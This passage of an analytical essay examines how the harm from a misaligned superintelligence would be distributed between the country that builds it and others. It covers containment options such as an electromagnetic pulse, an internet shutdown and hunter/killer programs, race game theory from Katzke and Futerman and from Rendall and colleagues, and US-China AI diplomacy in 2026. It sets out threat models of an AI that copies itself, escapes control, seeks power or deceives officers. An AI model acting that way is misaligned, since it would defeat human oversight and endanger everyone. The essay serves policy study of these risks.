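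The United States could try to shift most of this harm to other countries by detonating the warheads over foreign data centers. But to a foreign government, that would look like the start of a nuclear war. Unless the United States had convinced other nuclear powers of its intentions beforehand, they might respond with their own weapons, and the retaliation could kill far more Americans than the AI's first attacks. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, partly for this reason.

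### Who would pay for an internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and factories. Who bore the harm would depend on how the United States carried out the shutdown.

One method targets the system that networks use to share which addresses they can reach. If the large companies that form the backbone of the internet all withdrew this information at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably based outside the United States. The US government might be able to force the American ones to act, but that could just isolate the United States from the rest of the world. The version of the plan that the country could most easily carry out alone might therefore be the one that most concentrates the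 damage at home.

Another method is to attack the internet's directory, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run the main directory servers. Nine have headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve switched off their servers, stored copies would keep the directory working for a while, but after a day most lookups would probably fail. This would harm every country with internet access. The AI might be affected less than people, since it could use the numerical addresses directly.

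Governments could also disconnect cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. They could not realistically disconnect all of them, since there are more than a thousand such buildings and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Those exchange points include sites in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Virginia. Brazil and Germany could therefore lose vital infrastructure because of an AI built in California, even if it had never run on their territory.

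None of these methods would destroy the AI. Copies could keep running on machines they already controlled, and might communicate over satellites or private networks. People would then have to track them down without the internet. A shutdown would do more harm to whichever side was less prepared to work offline.

### Sending other programs after it

The third option is to release specialized AI programs against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power to deny it to the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for copies of the AI and remove them.

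Both would have to break into other people's computers. If copies of the AI were hiding on the hospital network in C, the vermin would compete with them for the same processors, and the hospital might be unable to use its records. Vermeer suggests building in a switch to turn the vermin off after the crisis, but notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

Hunter/killer programs, built to find and disable a rogue AI, would have entire data centers set aside for them, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could seize. But the programs might have to be nearly as independent as the rogue AI to defeat it, and then people could lose control of them too. If the United States built such a program and it went wrong, the country would be responsible for a second dangerous system, and the first victims could be computer owners anywhere the program had searched.

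Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but still highly speculative. He finds that no existing measure would reliably stop an AI that has spread around the world. Planning between countries could help local and national authorities act together quickly, before only global options remain.

Acting early could increase the developing state's share of the harm while reducing the amount it suffers. Suppose state A built the system and hosts all of it. If A shuts it down in the first week, A suffers 50 units of harm and other countries suffer 10, so the concentration of harm is 83 percent. If A hesitates and the system spreads, a worldwide internet shutdown might cause 300 units of harm to A, six times as much, and 1,700 to other countries, for a concentration of 15 percent.

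## What the argument gives a government deciding whether to build

A government that cares only about its own people has a reason for caution whenever a misaligned AI might kill them, whether or not anyone abroad would die too. It compares what its own country could lose if it builds and if it does not, and its share of the world's total harm does not affect that comparison. The claim that the builder is hit first therefore adds little to a government's reasons to fear its own system, and matters more for how much it should fear a rival's.

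### A system strong enough to win any war

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually argue that the first country to have it could defeat all the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same assumption to argue against racing. A system that could overcome the armed forces of any great power could also overcome those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's existence.

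The argument leaves open how likely a loss of control is, but it implies that the risk is higher if the racers are right that building first would bring a decisive military advantage. A country would gain that advantage only if its system improved too quickly for rivals to catch up. Methods that controlled a weaker version might then fail on a much stronger one, and engineers would have little time to develop new methods. A race adds to the danger because it gives each side a reason to move people and money from safety research into making its system more powerful.

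This argument gives a self-interested state a strong reason for caution, no matter whom a misaligned AI would act against first. It doesn't imply that the builder would suffer more than anyone else. Katzke and Futerman write that losing control would leave all of humanity extremely vulnerable, including the state responsible. A Chinese leader could accept the whole argument and still fear an American loss of control as much as a Chinese one.

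*AI 2027* also raises the danger that the few people in control of an obedient system could use it to seize power at home. A government deciding whether to build has to consider this danger, even though misalignment would not be the cause.

Someone could reject the argument by denying that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Its benefits might spread gradually, as those of the Industrial Revolution did, while other states kept pace. But a government that believes this no longer has the main reason to race, which is to gain that advantage before a rival does.

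### When each side would rather hold back

Two states may both see the danger and race anyway. In a prisoner's dilemma, like the conflict between humans and AI that Salib and Goldstein describe, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and builds only if it expects the other to build. With the United States and China as the players, their payoffs are:

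| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US builds** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

These payoffs follow the paper's written explanation, not its printed table. If the table were read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, holding back would be the best choice in every case.

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and 2 by building. If China builds, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. Raising the lone builder's payoff from 2 to 12 would turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would then do better by building, regardless of what the other did.

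Whether building alone is worth 2 or 12 depends largely on how dangerous it is. Suppose a lone builder gets 12 if it keeps control of its system and nothing if it loses control. With a 10 percent chance of losing control, building alone is worth 10.8 on average, which is more than mutual restraint is worth, so each state is tempted to break an agreement. With a 20 percent chance, it is worth only 9.6, which is less than mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival would rather hold back. A government that cares nothing for other countries can therefore gain a reason to cooperate just by raising its estimate of the danger to itself.

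The United States needs little trust in China to justify holding back. In the table, it does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that treaty monitoring could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

Rendall and colleagues also think monitoring is feasible. States are often reluctant to let inspectors in, because inspectors who check for a banned weapon may learn about permitted ones. But a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centers that other states could see from outside, and a country could keep those separate from the computers its military uses. They are less confident about the long run, since better algorithms might eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

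### A 10 percent risk against a 20 percent risk

Katzke and Futerman use another example to show why a self-interested state might build superintelligence even if it takes the danger seriously. In the example, the United States is close to developing superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, and the United States regards these outcomes as equally bad. The United States builds because it sees a 10 percent risk of disaster if it does and a 20 percent risk if it waits.

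The United States needs to trust China far more in this example than in the table of payoffs. It would wait only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. This is because winning the race is much worse than having no race in the table, while in the example a successful American project leaves the United States no worse off.

The paper gives reasons to think that even a successful project would have serious downsides. Suppose building also carried a 12 percent chance that a rival would start a ruinous war to stop it. The chance of avoiding both war and loss of control would be 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79, so building would carry a 21 percent risk, slightly more than waiting.

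The 20 percent may also depend on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American talk of a race could push it to try. If they are right, an American decision to build might cause some of the danger it is meant to prevent, while a believable decision to wait might lower the 20 percent.

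Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make the world safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that time for safety work. If an American lead of several months cut the risk of losing control from 10 percent to 5, the case for building would be stronger.

Rendall and colleagues doubt his assumptions that China would not attack before the United States finished and that the United States would use its lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that China would be least likely to attack if it thought it could still win, which would require a close race. In a close race, the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

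### If a rival's failure stays in the rival's country

Katzke and Futerman's example counts every bad outcome of a Chinese project as a disaster for the United States. Suppose instead, as their paper does not, that a fraction f of the 20 percent is failures that ruin China but leave the United States unharmed. The risk of waiting is then 20 percent × (1 − f), while the risk of building is still 10 percent.

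| Fraction of the 20 percent that harms only China (f) | Risk to the US if it waits | Risk to the US if it builds | Better choice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | Build |
| 0.25 | 15% | 10% | Build |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | Neither |
| 0.75 | 5% | 10% | Wait |

There is no case for building once f reaches one half. The risk of building is the same at every value of f, because an American failure would ruin the United States whether or not the harm spread to other countries. In this example, the belief that a misaligned AI mainly harms its builder encourages caution only because it makes the rival's project less frightening.

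However, a value of f as high as one half is hard to justify, because China would have to lose control at least half the time. The 20 percent includes cases in which China keeps control of its system and dominates the United States, and those cases are just as bad wherever an AI that escapes control does its damage. If China would lose control 10 percent of the time, the same rate the United States expects for itself, f could be at most 0.1, and waiting would still carry an 18 percent risk.

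If AI failures harm only the country that caused them, an American official who thinks Chinese developers are reckless has less reason to race than one who thinks they are competent. Yet people who distrust China's safety standards often give that as a reason for the United States to build first.

But such a failure probably would not stay in China. The example concerns a system that could defeat any military, and it is unclear what would stop it from spreading if it escaped. Even a system that captured only the Chinese government would gain an army and nuclear weapons. A much weaker system might do all its damage in China, but it could not have given China dominance either, so the United States would have had less to fear from waiting.

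If China were hit first and other countries later, the United States would gain only a warning. Suppose China would lose control half the time, and the warning would let Americans protect themselves in 30 percent of those cases. Then f is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and waiting carries a 17 percent risk. The warning might help even less, since Vermeer found no existing measure that would reliably stop an AI once it had spread around the world.

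Even a failure that stayed in China would hurt the United States through lost trade and broken supply chains. If such a failure did a tenth as much damage to the United States as a full disaster, f would have to reach about 0.56 before waiting became as safe as building.

### Whether to help a rival keep control

Believing that a misaligned AI would harm the country that built it first can make a government less willing to prevent a disaster abroad. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so every state has an incentive to share methods of aligning it. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

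An unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities, so the United States had an interest in preventing one. The comparison with AI is much weaker if a rival's misaligned AI would harm only the rival. A government that believed this might keep its safety methods to itself, or even sabotage the rival's safety research.

The incentive can reverse, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose again that China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence. If it does, it has a 50 percent chance of losing control without American help and a 10 percent chance with it. The United States regards Chinese dominance as half as bad as a loss of control that reaches America, and a loss of control that stays in China as harmless. The table gives the expected harm to the United States in points, each equal to a 1 percent chance of the worst outcome.

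| Where a Chinese failure does its damage | Cost without American help | Cost with American help |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 15 | 11 |
| Only in China | 5 | 9 |

Helping China lowers the loss to the United States from 15 to 11 if a failure would affect everyone, but raises it from 5 to 9 if the failure would stay in China, because helping then replaces some failures that would not have harmed the United States with Chinese dominance.

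A government would also have no reason to help if it considered dominance by China as bad as extinction. Its loss would then be 20 with or without help, even if every failure spread. The argument for sharing therefore works only if a government thinks a failure would cross borders and be worse than losing to a rival. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say officials might not consider it worse, since some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Communist.

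Rendall and colleagues think an uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger everyone's survival, so all humanity would lose the race, including the country that built it first. If they are right, their advice to share safety methods is sound even for a selfish state that would otherwise prefer its rival to fail. Sharing would still have a drawback if the methods also helped the rival build faster. But states may disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everyone, so the benefit of improving its safety methods could outweigh that drawback.

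Teaching governments that a misaligned AI would first harm the country that built it is risky. It might persuade a leader to slow down at home, but that leader might then see a rival's recklessness as the rival's own problem.

### What Chinese officials say they fear

China has published warnings about losing control of AI since 2024. A safety framework released that September under the guidance of the country's internet regulator said nobody could rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The next edition, in September 2025, added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in the AI's intelligence might come first. NDTV reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this to threats to human survival.

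A third edition followed in September 2026. According to The Korea Times, it warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance about whether this could exceed human control. These warnings are about humanity in general and are closer to the view of Rendall and colleagues than to the claim that the builder suffers first.

In May 2026, China also issued guidelines for its own developers. They require companies that make AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also state that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The Chinese government would have reason to impose such rules whether it expected a failure to stay in China or spread abroad.

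In September 2026, however, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical information infrastructure. That danger would exist even if the models did exactly what their users wanted, because someone could use them to attack Chinese networks. But Chen was clearly worried that a system built in one country could harm another.

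Chinese officials may also have strategic reasons for what they say. The Korea Times column reports that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings of 2026 as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A country that is behind has reason to be suspicious when the country in the lead proposes that everyone stop. It could reject the proposal and still accept that the danger is real.

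### What American officials say they fear

American officials have also called the other country's AI a danger. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expects the main threat to come from a rival's obedient systems will find little comfort in learning that a misaligned system would hurt its builder first.

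President Trump has been more relaxed about AI than many of the people who build it. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, he called it "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation", but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. The same week, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

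The administration has so far left most safety measures to the companies. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to help keep the United States in the lead. In early December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee will oversee those teams, and the companies want it to meet by January 31, 2027. The same report says Trump does not share the fear of losing control and maintains that nobody can hold back AI development.

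In terms of Katzke and Futerman's example, the president seems to put the risk of building well below 10 percent. If he put it at 1 percent, f would have to reach 0.95 before waiting looked as safe as building. Where a Chinese failure would do its damage would then hardly matter to his decision, and probably only evidence about the danger of American systems would change his mind.

### The dialogue between the two governments

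High-level talks on AI between the United States and China go back at least to May 2024, when officials met in Geneva. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed that humans rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

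ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which the White House calls the two countries' dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence".

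In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Sharing testing methods is a modest version of what Rendall and colleagues recommend. It makes sense for the United States only if a Chinese failure could hurt Americans, or if Americans expect to learn as much from the exchange as they contribute.

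Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

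Katzke and Futerman point out that a public promise is a weak commitment because a state that breaks it loses only some credibility. They doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a threat to a state's survival, so they rely on monitoring. The Shenzhen understanding also limits only how the two armed forces use AI, not what either country builds. It could prevent an obedient system from starting a war too quickly for people to intervene, but a misaligned system might ignore the rule or deceive the officers whose approval it needed.

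Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, and China objected. Such limits may reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence first, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States intends to win a race, which would make them less likely to trust an American promise to hold back. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

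### Deciding whom to blame

The incident channel could matter most if a government cannot tell whether a misaligned AI or a foreign state is attacking it. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described above, tested this problem with a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants, acting as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, had to work out what the attack meant for the country, discuss responses and recommend one to the president.

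Smith and colleagues found that the participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. For example, a government that blamed China might prepare to retaliate, while one that blamed a rogue AI might need China's help to shut down copies on Chinese machines, and retaliation would probably end any chance of getting that help.

Many participants also thought the United States lacked the means to respond to such an attack. If a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. The participants wanted faster ways to analyze AI systems and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure, and a detailed plan ready before the crisis. A state that decides not to build would still need these measures, because they would also help against a system built elsewhere.

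Four runs of an exercise reveal a weakness in the idea that a state can ignore a rival's failure, though they cannot predict what a real president would do. A Chinese system might escape, damage China first, and then disrupt the American power grid. If Washington mistook this for a deliberate attack, Americans might suffer more from the war that followed than from the AI. China could make the same mistake if an American system damaged its networks, and Chen's warning suggests that Chinese officials might already be inclined to blame the United States.

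A telephone line would help only if someone answered and believed the caller. According to The Korea Times column, Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon. Even if Beijing called to say that an AI system had escaped, Washington would have reason to doubt it, because a state that had launched an attack on purpose might say the same thing.

To be believed, the builder's government would have to provide evidence, such as records of what the system had done. It might not have those records if the developer withheld them, as Representative Casar complained OpenAI had done with its logs.
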